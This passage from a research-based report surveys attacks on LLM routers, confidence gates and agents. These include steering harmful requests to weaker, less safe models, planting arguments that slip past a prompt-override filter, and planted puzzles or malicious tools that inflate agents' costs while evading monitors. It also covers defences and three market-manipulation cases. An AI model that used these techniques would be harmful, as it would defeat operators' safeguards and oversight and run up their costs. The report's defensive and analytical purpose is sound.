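| Small text classifier | 98.6% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 38.8% |
| Matrix factorisation, which learns how well each model suits a request | 99.2% | 62.8% | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Comparison with similar past requests | 89.6% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 17.8% |
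| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

Seeing the scores raised average success from 68% to 93% when the attacker wanted the strong model, and from 41% to 63% when it wanted the weak one. The box-free results probably overstate what an outsider could do, because that attack used the four routers under test to find its example questions. It ran a large collection of questions through them and kept those that all four scored alike.

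Attackers with more access to the router did not always succeed more often. The white-box method worked directly only on the language-model router, where it made the router choose the strong model 69.2% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the attacker who saw only scores. The researchers attributed this to the white-box attacker having tuned its text on open-ended questions, which made the text less effective on maths problems. Knowing what requests the text would accompany seems to have mattered more here than seeing inside the router.

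Attackers could steer requests to the strong model more easily than to the weak one, probably because strange text tends to look difficult. On the other two test sets, the grey-box attacker tried to make the language-model router send more requests to the weak model, but that model's share fell from 50% to 32.5% on one set and to 42.9% on the other.

### Forcing the weak model

An attacker might want the weaker model because it refuses fewer harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues assembled 250 harmful prompts and found that the weak model gave a harmful answer to 76% of them and the strong model to about 10%. On the matrix-factorisation router, an attacker who could see the scores raised the share of harmful answers from 42.8% to 73.4%. On the small classifier, the share rose only from 45.2% to 52.4%, and on the language-model router it fell slightly.

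A similar weakness turned up in a widely used product, OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a router that chose between models. In 2025 the security firm Adversa AI reported that adding a short phrase to a harmful request could send it to a cheaper, less secure model. Unlike a false claim of complexity, the phrase was in ordinary language and did not require an automatic search.

Routers send some harmful requests to the weak model even when the attacker does nothing to steer them. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers on a standard set of harmful requests and found that most went to the weak model, Mistral 7B. That model complied with every request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. This routing fits the routers' objective if harmful requests are easy to answer and the objective counts only how well a model answers them.

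### Wrong decisions and review load

Hu and colleagues studied confidence gates by testing Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability, a choice from a list or a level on a scale instead of text. Their attacker writes part of the material that Jev judges, such as a support ticket or a note on an insurance claim, and can see Jev's answers and confidence. The researchers started from questions that Jev answered correctly and counted only edits that did not change which answer was correct.

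Across twelve types of edit, the attacks turned 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. When the original requests were repeated, 0.17% of the answers were wrong. Planted commands worked best, and the most direct kind succeeded 92.0% of the time. But a bad argument for the wrong answer, with no command in it, succeeded 77.2% of the time, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions would probably miss it.

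The paper distinguishes two goals an attacker might have. An attack on *integrity* gets the service to act on a wrong decision. An attack on *review load* lowers the program's confidence in correct decisions, so people have to handle cases it could have settled. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 cases that Jev normally gets right with high confidence.

| | Correct automatic decisions | Wrong automatic decisions | Cases sent to people |
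|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, gate at 0.8 | 994 | 0 | 6 |
| Attack, gate at 0.8 | 449 | 138 | 413 |
| Attack, gate at 0.99 | about 347 | about 30 | about 623 |

With the gate at 0.8, 23.5% of the decisions that still took effect under attack were wrong. Raising the gate to 0.99 prevented most of the wrong actions but sent about 50% more cases to people for review. At 1.50 per review, the review cost for a thousand attacked cases would be about 620 at the lower gate and 935 at the higher one, compared with 9 when nobody attacks. On these figures, the operator can trade wrong actions against review costs, but no setting avoids both.

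The review load in this experiment was a by-product, because every search aimed at a wrong answer. An attacker who wanted only to fill the reviewers' queue could search for edits that lower confidence instead, and might send more cases to review. Filling the queue could also help a different attack, since a tired reviewer with a long queue is more likely to approve a bad case.

The edits the researchers had found for Jev caused a different mix of failures in other models. Kev-4B mostly lost confidence, sending 49% of attacked cases to people and taking a wrong action in only 2.5%. Decider-4B stayed confident and took a wrong action in 33.3%. An attacker would therefore prefer to target a service that runs on Kev-4B to overload reviewers, or one that runs on Decider-4B to get a fraudulent claim approved.

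Seeing Jev's responses helped the attacker considerably. On a sample of 465 pairs of questions and attack methods, a single attempt changed 13.1% of decisions, while a full search that used the responses changed 43.2%. Part of that gain came from having more attempts. The edits found by the search also worked on eight other models without further searching, changing 34.0% to 51.7% of correct decisions.

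The researchers then attacked a working request filter, built on Jev, that rejects any message scoring 2 or more for trying to override a model's rules. The filter gave one such message a score of 2.5 and rejected it. After the researchers inserted an argument that the message was harmless, its average score fell to 1.8, and the filter let it through in all three trials, with no person reviewing either decision.

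### Detectors, and routing that accounts for security

A defence has to cost much less than the strong model, or it cancels the savings. Shafran and colleagues tried a cheap filter that measures how natural a request looks. On one router, it caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they changed their search to favour natural-looking strings, the same filter caught none of the altered requests.

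RerouteGuard, the detector that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built, uses a small language model to compare each new request with four normal ones. It takes 0.009 seconds and blocks a request if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. In the main tests, it cut the success rate of all three attack methods to zero. Attackers who could see its scores and adapted to them also failed, but those who could see its internal workings still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. Having four routers vote on each request made almost no difference, because the same strings tended to fool all of them.

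These results may overstate the detector's accuracy, because its training examples came from the same three attack methods as the tests. False alarms could also be a problem. The paper reports an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a rate of 2.5% means blocking about 25 legitimate requests for every attack. RerouteGuard was wrong on about 4% of genuinely hard questions, which are the ones that most need the strong model.

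Another response is to change what the router optimises. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, argue that a single measure of quality misleads a router, because the most useful model is often not the safest. Of the 12 models they tested, the one that ranked first for security ranked ninth for usefulness. Their router, SCRouter, predicts usefulness and security separately for each pairing of model and answer-length limit. A small classifier estimates how likely the request is to be security-sensitive, and SCRouter uses that estimate to weight the two predictions before factoring in cost.

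The researchers scored routers across a range of costs, with 0 for choosing at random and 100 for making the best choice every time. SCRouter scored 60.9, and the best existing router scored 48.0. Most of the gain came from security-sensitive requests, where SCRouter scored 72.0 and the existing router scored 39.1. The safer choice was not always more expensive, since a good response to a harmful request is often a short refusal. One model was most secure when limited to 120 tokens, roughly a paragraph, but needed about 4,000 to be most useful.

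This approach has its own drawbacks. The researchers had to collect and label about 6 million responses, and an operator that changed its models would probably need new ones. The classifier recognised 99.6% of security-sensitive requests from sources like those in its training data but only 74.2% from new sources, and SCRouter treated the ones it missed as ordinary. It also mistook about 13% of ordinary requests from new sources for security-sensitive ones, which could get them a safer but less useful answer.

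Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not test SCRouter against text designed to mislead it. Its classifier is another low-compute estimate based on the user's words, so an attacker might make a harmful request look ordinary, much as others make an easy request look hard. Better security scores would also do little to limit the operator's costs, since an attacker can still make a harmless question look as if it needs the strong model.

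## Attacks that use up a system's budget or capacity

A *resource-exhaustion attack* uses input that makes a system spend much more time, money or energy on a case than normal. The operator can lose far more this way than when an attacker fools a router, which can waste little more than the router was saving. These attacks work because operators plan for average cases, while attackers can choose to send the worst ones.

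### Why a busy system has little protection

Suppose a program can handle an average of 100 cases an hour. Cases arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and each one waits in a queue until the program is free. Queueing theorists call this the M/M/1 model. If λ cases arrive per hour, the average time a case spends in the system, including the wait, is

1 / (100 − λ) hours

A case spends 3 minutes in the system at 80 arrivals an hour, 12 minutes at 95 and 60 minutes at 99. The time is inversely proportional to the spare capacity, 100 − λ, where λ is the number of arrivals an hour, so the last few arrivals add most of the delay.

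An operator that cares about cost per case will still want to run close to the limit. If the program costs 60 an hour, each case costs 0.75 at 80 cases an hour and 0.63 at 95. But to raise the average time to an hour, an attacker needs to add 19 cases an hour to a system running at 80 and only four to one running at 95.

One slow case can do more harm than many ordinary ones. The table shows the effect of adding an average of one ten-minute case per hour when cases usually take 36 seconds. The figures use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which extends the model to cases of any length.

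| Normal arrivals per hour | Average time, no attack | Average time for a normal case, with one ten-minute case an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | The queue grows without limit |
| 99 | 60 minutes | The queue grows without limit |

These are long-run averages, and a queue takes time to build, so a short attack would do less harm. The same arithmetic applies to the people who review a program's uncertain decisions. In both cases, the attacker needs to know what makes a case slow, but not what the system is trying to achieve. Knowing that the operator wants low costs does help the attacker choose a target, because it suggests there is little spare capacity.

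### Hash tables, cloud servers and sponge examples

Programs use hash tables to store and find items quickly. A formula called the hash function turns each item into a bucket number, and the program searches only that bucket. If the items spread out evenly, adding one takes about the same time no matter how many are already stored. If they all land in one bucket, the program must compare each new item with every earlier one. Adding n items then takes about n²/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 items.

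Ordinary data almost never causes enough collisions to slow a hash table severely, but Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker could do so on purpose. With about an hour of computing, they found large sets of text strings that would all collide in one of two versions of the programming language Perl. Adding 90,000 of these strings to a hash table took almost two hours in the version they were meant for, and less than two seconds in the other. The two versions used different hash functions for the same purpose, so the attack depended on knowing the function. The attacker also had to get the system to accept enough of the strings.

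In another test, Crosby and Wallach sent chosen packets to Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders. The packets arrived more slowly than a dial-up modom could send them, yet they made Bro drop 71% of its traffic, which could have hidden a second attack. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, was much less affected and took only 38% longer. Their remedy was to choose the hash function at random when the program starts, so that even someone who has read the code can't predict which items will collide.

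Cloud services can avoid long queues through autoscaling, which means renting more machines when traffic rises. An attack then raises the service's bill instead of causing long delays, and *DDoS Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2015) describes how attackers exploit this pay-as-you-go pricing. In a *yo-yo attack*, the attacker sends a burst of traffic until the service adds machines, waits for the service to remove them, and repeats. Suppose a service adds machines five minutes into a burst and keeps them for 20 minutes after it ends. An attacker who sends traffic for ten minutes in every 30 makes the service pay for extra machines for 25 of those 30 minutes. Real users also get slow service at the start of each burst. The attacker needs to know roughly when the service adds and removes machines, which it may be able to work out from response times.

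One defence is to check whether traffic is legitimate before paying to serve it. *SPARK* (2026) combines such a filter with autoscaling and reports that this reduces scaling caused by attacks. But a legitimate rush of customers can look much like an attack, and *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) describes telling the two apart as a continuing challenge.

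*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks, whose hardware designers had also focused on average performance. A sponge example is an input designed to make a network use as much energy or time as possible. Some hardware saves energy by skipping zeros in the network's calculations, so a sponge example for image recognition can work by reducing the number of zeros. Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200 on established vision and language models. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), they also used a single input to raise a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds, without being able to see how the service worked.

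*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to find sponge examples. One needs full access to the model, while the other repeatedly varies a set of inputs and can work without any knowledge of the model.

### Making a model reason for longer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Providers charge for these steps by the token and often hide them from users. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated puzzles in material an application would read, such as a web page. The model worked through the puzzle and then gave the user a normal answer. If the user has a free or flat-rate account, the company running the application pays for the extra tokens.

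Across nine models, the largest increases in reasoning tokens were 13-fold on factual questions, 46-fold on reading comprehension and 12-fold on longer reasoning problems. The 46-fold increase was partly due to a low starting point, because OpenAI's o1 normally used only 160 reasoning tokens on reading comprehension. The attack brought it to between 7,150 and 7,710 on every set of questions. At $270 per million output tokens, the price the paper gives for GPT-5.5 Pro, 7,000 extra tokens would cost about $1.90. Accuracy usually changed by less than ten percentage points, so users would have had little reason to complain.

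The attacker needed to know only what makes a model reason at length, not the application's objective. The problems that make a model reason longest aren't always the ones people find hardest. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An attacker with no access to the target can develop the text on another model, and when this was tested, the increase ranged from 2.9-fold to 12-fold.

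Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in files read by coding agents. The largest increase in reasoning was 2.8-fold for Claude Code, 4.3-fold for Codex and 12.7-fold for OpenCode, and the finished code still passed all its tests. Newer models were not more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1,700 reasoning tokens, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900.

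Three tools for detecting malicious prompts missed the attack. Having another model filter or rewrite the web page beforehand lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% or less. Kumar and colleagues suggest deciding how much reasoning to allow based only on the user's question, which the attacker can't edit, but they did not test this.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, automated the search for questions that take a model a lot of computation to answer. Their program mixes up the facts and questions in maths problems and keeps the versions that produce the longest responses. It uses only the text the model returns and needs about 60 queries per model. On competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's longest response to the altered problems was 26.1 times as long as its longest response to the originals. The method was much weaker in other cases, such as simple arithmetic problems, where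 Gemini 2.5 Flash's average response was only 1.3 times as long as normal.

Questions found using a small open model also worked on four other models, making their average responses 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. Unlike the planted puzzles, the attacker has to send these questions from their own account. An attacker who pays by the token would run up their own bill, so the attack makes more sense against a free or flat-rate service.

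### Tools that keep an agent busy

Providers limit the length of a single response, but an agent may produce many responses during one task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a tool the agent uses. The tool holds back its result until the agent completes a series of unnecessary steps, each with a lot of text. It then returns the correct result, so the final answer can look normal.

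In tests on six models, average output rose to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request, or 65 to 658 times the normal amount. The model with the 658-fold increase normally wrote 87 tokens. The attack worked and the agent still completed the task 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

The attack also affected other users, slowing a normal workload on the same machines to about half its usual speed. The same slowdown would cut the capacity of the program in the queueing example to 50 cases an hour, and with 80 arriving each hour, its queue would grow without limit.

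This attack depends on the agent's objective more than the planted puzzles do. The agent keeps going because it needs the tool's result to complete the task. But the attacker doesn't have to know the objective in advance, since the agent's request shows what it needs from the tool.

Monitors that look for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged less than 3% of these attacks. Each step looked like a required part of using the tool, and none contained harmful content. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the resources used, but the attack adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible.

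The experiments took place in a simulator, with tasks that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack in OpenClaw, a working AI assistant that users can extend with *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code from other people. The malicious skill made the agent go through a long verification process before giving it the result. The table compares the typical cost of a normal request with the cost under the most demanding version of the attack.

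| Model | Normal request | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011, with no result | 5.4-fold |

These costs use list prices and ignore discounts for text the provider has already processed, so actual bills could be lower. Across all versions of the attack, input tokens rose 2.7-fold to 16.4-fold, and output tokens rose at most 15.6-fold. These increases were much smaller than in the simulator, partly because the agents could write scripts to produce the long text the skill required. Normal requests also already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, because the assistant sends the model a large set of instructions every time.

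The failed Claude run was the most expensive. A chat window may reveal the attack by showing the repeated tool calls, while a scheduled task may show the user nothing as it runs.

### Paying for the same text again

Much of the extra cost in OpenClaw came from text that the model had already read. At each step, an agent's control program typically sends the model the record so far, and the provider charges for it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a simple formula for the total. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens, the total input over N model calls is

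N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2

If an agent starts with a 1,000-token prompt and keeps each 2,000-token tool result in its input, ten calls use 100,000 input tokens and 20 calls use 400,000. As with the overloaded hash table, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the work. An attacker who controls a tool can make its results longer or encourage the agent to make more calls. The attacker needs to know that the agent keeps old results, but not why the agent wanted them.

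The researchers' most extreme session used 14,293 times as many input tokens in total as in its first call. That ratio exaggerates the effect of an attack, because the total also grows in long legitimate sessions. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with a maximum of $0.025 for normal sessions. In separate reruns, keeping the full record raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%.

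Deleting old results saves money but can stop the agent from working. Of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, only two succeeded when the researchers deleted those results. When they compressed the results instead, 10 succeeded with one provider's model and 11 with another's. Few developers seem to have added protections. Among 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for connecting agents to tools, only 17 had a relevant safeguard, and only one of those limited cost.

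### Fixed budgets and what they block

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a defence that limits what an agent may do and how many tokens it may use. Before the agent starts, a trusted control program divides the task into approved subtasks and lists the tools allowed for each. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't add subtasks. Each subtask gets a single token budget, based on how many tokens similar tasks used when nobody was attacking. Retrying or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget.

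The control program reserves enough tokens for each model call before allowing it. It also checks the company's own records to see whether a subtask is complete, because an attacker could fake a tool's completion message. A run can make at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls. If a subtask runs out of budget or gets stuck, the agent can try to recover up to three times per run, using a separate budget of 10% of the run's total tokens.

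The researchers compared this system with an agent that followed the same approved subtasks but had none of the new budgets or checks. The table gives their results with Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with the defence | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
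| Repeated text that stays in the agent's record | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | – | 3 percentage points fewer |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence cut token use by 77% for the very long tool result, which was the attack that used the most tokens, compared with 22.5% for repeated text and 5% for false errors.

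Without an attack, the defence did not reduce the overall success rate. Success fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in some areas, such as telecoms and retail, but the test sets were so small that each drop was only one or two tasks. The paper does not separately count the legitimate tasks that the limits stopped. Both agents also worked from approved subtasks, so the comparison leaves out any tasks lost by refusing requests that no approved plan covers. Such plans are probably easier to write for processing refunds than for open-ended research.

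The limits did more damage to legitimate work when the agent was under attack. With the largest amount of repeated text, the defended agent completed 14 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended one. Recovery prevented much larger losses. Averaged over the strengths of each attack, the defended agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with recovery and only 21% to 31% without it. If a strict budget had no way to recover, an attacker could therefore make the task fail just by using up the budget.

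## Three markets where traders steered automated systems

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments. In the three cases below, traders steered automated systems for profit in real markets, and regulators, prosecutors or courts later described how. The systems ran electricity auctions, traded Norwegian shares and traded cryptocurrency. These cases don't establish how often steering happens, since they became public only because someone noticed strange trades or a large loss.

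### JPMorgan's power plants

Grid operators in parts of the US buy electricity through automated auctions. In the main auction, held a day ahead, power plants submit the prices they want for each hour, and software schedules the plants that appear cheapest. A second auction adjusts the plan on the day. The operator normally pays every plant the market price for each megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy that 1,000 one-kilowatt heaters use in an hour.

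A gas plant cannot run at very low output, so in California it submits one price for the lowest level it can reliably maintain and separate prices for any power above that. If the market price does not cover the price asked by a plant chosen to run, the grid operator adds a *make-whole payment*. A plant that asked for $50 per MWh when the market price was $30 would get another $20 per MWh. The payment depends on the plant's asking price, not on what it spent, and the rules let a plant ask for up to twice its estimated costs for its minimum output. An expensive plant could therefore make a good profit if it got the software to choose it.

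A trading unit of the bank JPMorgan found a way to steer the software that chooses which power plants run, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how the unit took short-term rights to two gas plants at Huntington Beach, California, in January 2010. It wanted experience of the market before it took control of several other old plants. The two plants cost about $45 per MWh to run, while day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35, so the software rarely chose them. The unit tried various ways of bidding for eight months and lost money.

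In September 2010 it began what investigators called Strategy A. For one plant, it asked for $8,199 an hour for the minimum output of 91 MWh, or about $90 per MWh, twice the estimated cost. For any power above the minimum it bid minus $30, the lowest price the rules allowed, which meant it offered to pay the operator $30 to take each extra MWh.

Suppose the software considers buying 100 MWh above the minimum. The average price of the whole block is

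(8,199 − 30 × 100) / (91 + 100) = 5,199 / 191, or about $27 per MWh

That is below the usual market price, so the plant looks cheap even though it is expensive to run.

Producing all that power would have been a mistake for JPMorgan. At a market price of $33 per MWh, the block would have earned $6,303 an hour, more than the $5,199 JPMorgan had asked for, so JPMorgan would have received no make-whole payment. If every MWh cost $45 to produce, it would have lost about $2,300 an hour.

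The unit avoided this by using the second auction, where a plant can buy back power it sold the day before instead of producing it. The unit usually bid about 20% above the day-ahead price, which was often enough for the software to cut the plant to its minimum output. The make-whole payment formula included a measure of how much of the extra power a plant had delivered. At minimum output that measure was zero, so the minus $30 bids barely reduced the payment. The plant could then collect the full price of its minimum output as well as the market revenue for the same power.

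Suppose the plant buys back the 100 MWh at $30. It keeps $3,303 of market revenue and spends about $4,100 to run at its minimum, so it loses about $800 an hour at market prices. If the operator then adds $8,199, the plant makes about $7,400. The real accounts for one plant on 22 September 2010 follow the same pattern.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Cost of buying power back | −$71,968 |
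| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

From September 2010 to March 2011, the two plants lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments, leaving a profit of $27 million before rent. In October 2010, staff gave managers a "blue sky" estimate for all the plants the unit would control. If similar bids kept getting similar responses, profits after rent would reach $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018.

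The software chose the block with the lowest average price, as its designers intended. The operator then paid under a different rule, which covered only the small, expensive part of the block, and JPMorgan profited from the difference between the two rules.

### How JPMorgan learned what the software would do

The unit presumably knew from the start that the software favoured cheap plants, but it still lost money for eight months. It also needed to know how the software and the payment formula would treat particular combinations of bids. It could not see rival bids, but the operator told it each day whether its plants had won, how much power they had sold and at what price. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the unit tested its strategies, studied the responses and could then usually predict what the software would do. The size of the buy-back bids suggests how exact this knowledge was,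 because a higher bid would have made the software more likely to cut the plant's output but could also have reduced the make-whole payment.

Investigators counted 12 strategies in California and the Midwest. Several exploited the software's need to account for how gradually a power plant can change its output. In one, traders bid minus $30 per MWh for the last hours of the day, so the software scheduled the plant to run at high output until midnight. The next day, they bid $999 per MWh for the two hours after midnight. The plant could not cut its output immediately, so the operator had to pay $999 per MWh for power with a market price of about $12. Between April and June 2011, the plants using this strategy received about $26 million in make-whole payments. The strategy worked because the software processed only one day's bids at a time. The traffic controller I-SIG had a similar weakness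 because it planned only two stages ahead.

Another strategy also involved human dispatchers. The unit sold a standby service for $1, which required the plant to run well above its minimum. It then offered energy at $999 per MWh in the second auction, so the software cut the plant to its minimum output. Dispatchers found that the plant could no longer provide the standby service, ordered it to produce more, and paid $999 per MWh for the extra power.

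Two attempts in the Midwest failed. In October 2010, the unit learned that its Michigan plant would run on a Sunday evening. In its bid for Monday, it then raised the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and its price for the first 14 hours from $80 to $1,000. The software would have kept the plant running and paid about $2.5 million for power that took $123,000 of gas to generate, but a human operator stepped in. In February 2011, the unit alternated low and high bids from hour to hour. The software scheduled the plant in both the cheap and the expensive hours but blocked make-whole payments for the expensive ones, so the unit lost $139,000 that day.

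Grid operators responded to the unit's bids by requesting five rule changes in 2011 and 2012, four of them as emergencies. FERC approved them all, but each change dealt with particular bidding practices, and the unit began 10 of the 12 strategies while FERC's enforcement staff were already investigating. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), a statement from the state's grid operator, describes a broader rule that worked better. The rule let the operator pay the market price instead of a plant's bid when the grid needed that plant for reliability. It prevented $227 million of excess costs in 2012, almost all of them from JPMorgan's units.

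In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the law.

### The robot that moved its prices after every trade

A *market maker* offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and aims to profit from the difference. The brokerage Timber Hill used a trading robot to do this on the Oslo stock exchange. In 2007 and 2008, two day traders who did not know each other found the same weakness in the robot, according to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012).

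The robot raised both its buying and selling prices when someone bought shares from it, and lowered both when someone sold to it. In some rarely traded shares, it did this regardless of the trade's size, even if the trader took only part of what it was offering. The two men noticed the pattern by watching orders and trades, and guessed that a program was responsible. Each then used the pattern in three phases.

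Suppose the robot buys at 100 kroner, sells at 101, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

| Phase | What the trader does | Robot's buying and selling prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 1,000 shares at 101 | 100.5 and 101.5 |
| 2 | Buys 10 shares each at 101.5, 102, 102.5 and 103 | 102.5 and 103.5 |
| 3 | Sells 520 shares at 102.5 and 520 at 102 | 101.5 and 102.5 |

The trader spends 105,090 kroner and receives 106,340, gaining 1,250. Selling the first 1,000 shares back immediately at 100.5 would have lost 500. The gain comes from the four small purchases in the second phase, which raise the price the robot will pay for the large holding. The traders also reversed the pattern, selling first, pushing the price down with small sales, and then buying back.

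The method depended on there being little other trading in the shares, because other people's orders could interrupt the price movement. For the same reason, the traders had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes. They sometimes lost money. Prosecutors counted 42 instances by one trader, with gross gains of 243,000 kroner, and 30 by the other, with gross gains of 156,442 kroner. These gains averaged about 5,800 and 5,200 kroner per instance, before the broker's fees.

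Knowing that the robot's objective was to keep buying and selling would have let the traders predict that it would probably take the shares back. But they could not have predicted from the objective that a purchase of ten shares could move the price as much as a purchase of a thousand, and they profited from that response. They learned the pattern from public orders and trades, without needing the robot's code, and the confirmation of each trade identified Timber Hill as the other party.

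The traders steered the robot with genuine purchases. The second phase changed the information the robot used to set its prices, because the robot treated small purchases as a sign of higher demand. The trades also set off automatic alarms in the exchange's surveillance system several times, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

### Bait for Ethereum's trading bots

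Ethereum is a public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions in blocks, with a new block added about every 12 seconds. Most transactions wait in a public queue before they enter a block. Trading bots watch this queue for a purchase large enough to raise a token's price. A bot then tries to buy just before that purchase and sell just after it, which traders call a *sandwich*.

The order of transactions is therefore worth money. Computers called validators take turns proposing blocks, and about 90% of them used software called MEV-Boost to get the most valuable ones. A specialist builder assembles each block and gives it to an intermediary called a relay. The relay sends the validator only a header, which summarises the block, and releases the contents once the validator signs it. By signing, the validator promises to publish the block as built. Withholding the contents protects the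 bots, because a validator that saw their trades before signing could rearrange them.

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from such bots. The US indictment, which *The Great MEV Heist* (2024) quotes at length, alleges that they first sent test transactions to learn what was most likely to attract the bots. Citing the indictment, CoinDesk (2024) reported that the brothers set up 16 validators and targeted three traders who ran bots.

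They then placed at least eight bait transactions. These were orders that would accept any price, according to *Post mortem* by Flashbots, the organisation that maintains MEV-Boost. Such an order offers an unusually large sandwich profit, because the bot can push the price up by any amount before the order goes through. The bots responded by spending about $25 million on thinly traded tokens, according to the indictment as reported in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*.

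The bait alone was not enough, because it loses money for its owner as long as the bot buys before it and sells after it. Suppose an automated exchange holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Someone places a bait order to spend $50,000 on tokens at any price. A bot first spends $100,000 and gets 50,000 tokens. The bait order then gets only 10,000 tokens for its $50,000. The bot sells its 50,000 tokens for about $138,900, a profit of about $38,900.

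Now suppose the owner already has 50,000 tokens and can remove the bait after the bot has committed to its purchase. The owner sells the tokens for $100,000 straight after the bot buys. The bot's tokens are then worth only about $33,300, so it has lost two-thirds of its money.

The brothers needed a software flaw to rearrange the transactions like this. When one of their validators had its turn, it signed an invalid header with two fields set to zero. The relay checked the signature but not whether the header was valid. Other computers on the network rejected the block when the relay tried to publish it, but the relay still released the full contents to the validator. The brothers could then reuse the bots' purchases in their own block, with different transactions around them. Their block would normally have had to race the relay's version, which has a head start, but the network had already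 rejected that version.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a trade prosecutors showed at the trial, in which a bot exchanged $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. Flashbots put the total loss at about $20 million, less than the figure in the indictment. Within four hours of the first public report, Flashbots released a fix that made relays hand over a block's contents only after successfully publishing the block.

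The financial columnist Matt Levine, whom *The Great MEV Heist* also quotes, distinguishes this from simply baiting the bots. In earlier cases, people had used oddly structured tokens to make bots lose money without any breach of secrecy. An attacker only had to know a bot's objective and control the token it was buying.

### What each method depended on

| | JPMorgan | Norwegian traders | Peraire-Bueno brothers |
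|---|---|---|---|
| What they knew | How the software chose plants and how the operator paid them | How the robot changed its prices after a trade | What kinds of order the bots would pursue, and a flaw in the relay |
| How they learned it | Market rules, test bids and daily results | Watching orders and trades | Test transactions for the bots; the relay's code was public |
| How they steered the system | Bids that made expensive plants look cheap | Small purchases that looked like demand | Orders that promised a large profit |
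| What made it profitable | A payment rule that departed from the software's objective | A predictable response in a market with few other traders | The power to reorder trades after the bots had committed to them |

Knowing the objective mattered most in the Ethereum case. The bots were built to seek profit, so they put about $25 million into transactions that the brothers had designed. But the brothers still needed tests to learn which orders attracted the bots most, and without the flaw in the relay, the bots would probably have made money from the bait.

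JPMorgan used the objective differently. Its minus $30 bids made sense only because the software favoured low prices, but the profit came from what happened after the software had chosen. A plant that simply bid low and produced the power would have lost money. The Norwegian traders relied least on the objective, since a market maker with the same objective would have given them much less to exploit if its price had depended on the number of shares.

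All three also needed a way to influence the decision. JPMorgan controlled power plants, the Norwegian traders had enough money to buy shares, and the brothers ran validators that could sometimes propose a block.

The remedies differed for the same reasons. California could keep its goal of buying cheap power and change what it paid. Timber Hill had adjusted its prices after every trade, whatever the trade's size, and stopped doing so, according to the Norwegian judgment. The fix to Ethereum's relays closed the flaw, but the bots still sought profitable trades as before, and Flashbots advised their operators to reconsider how much they were exposing to attack.

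### Manipulation or fair trading

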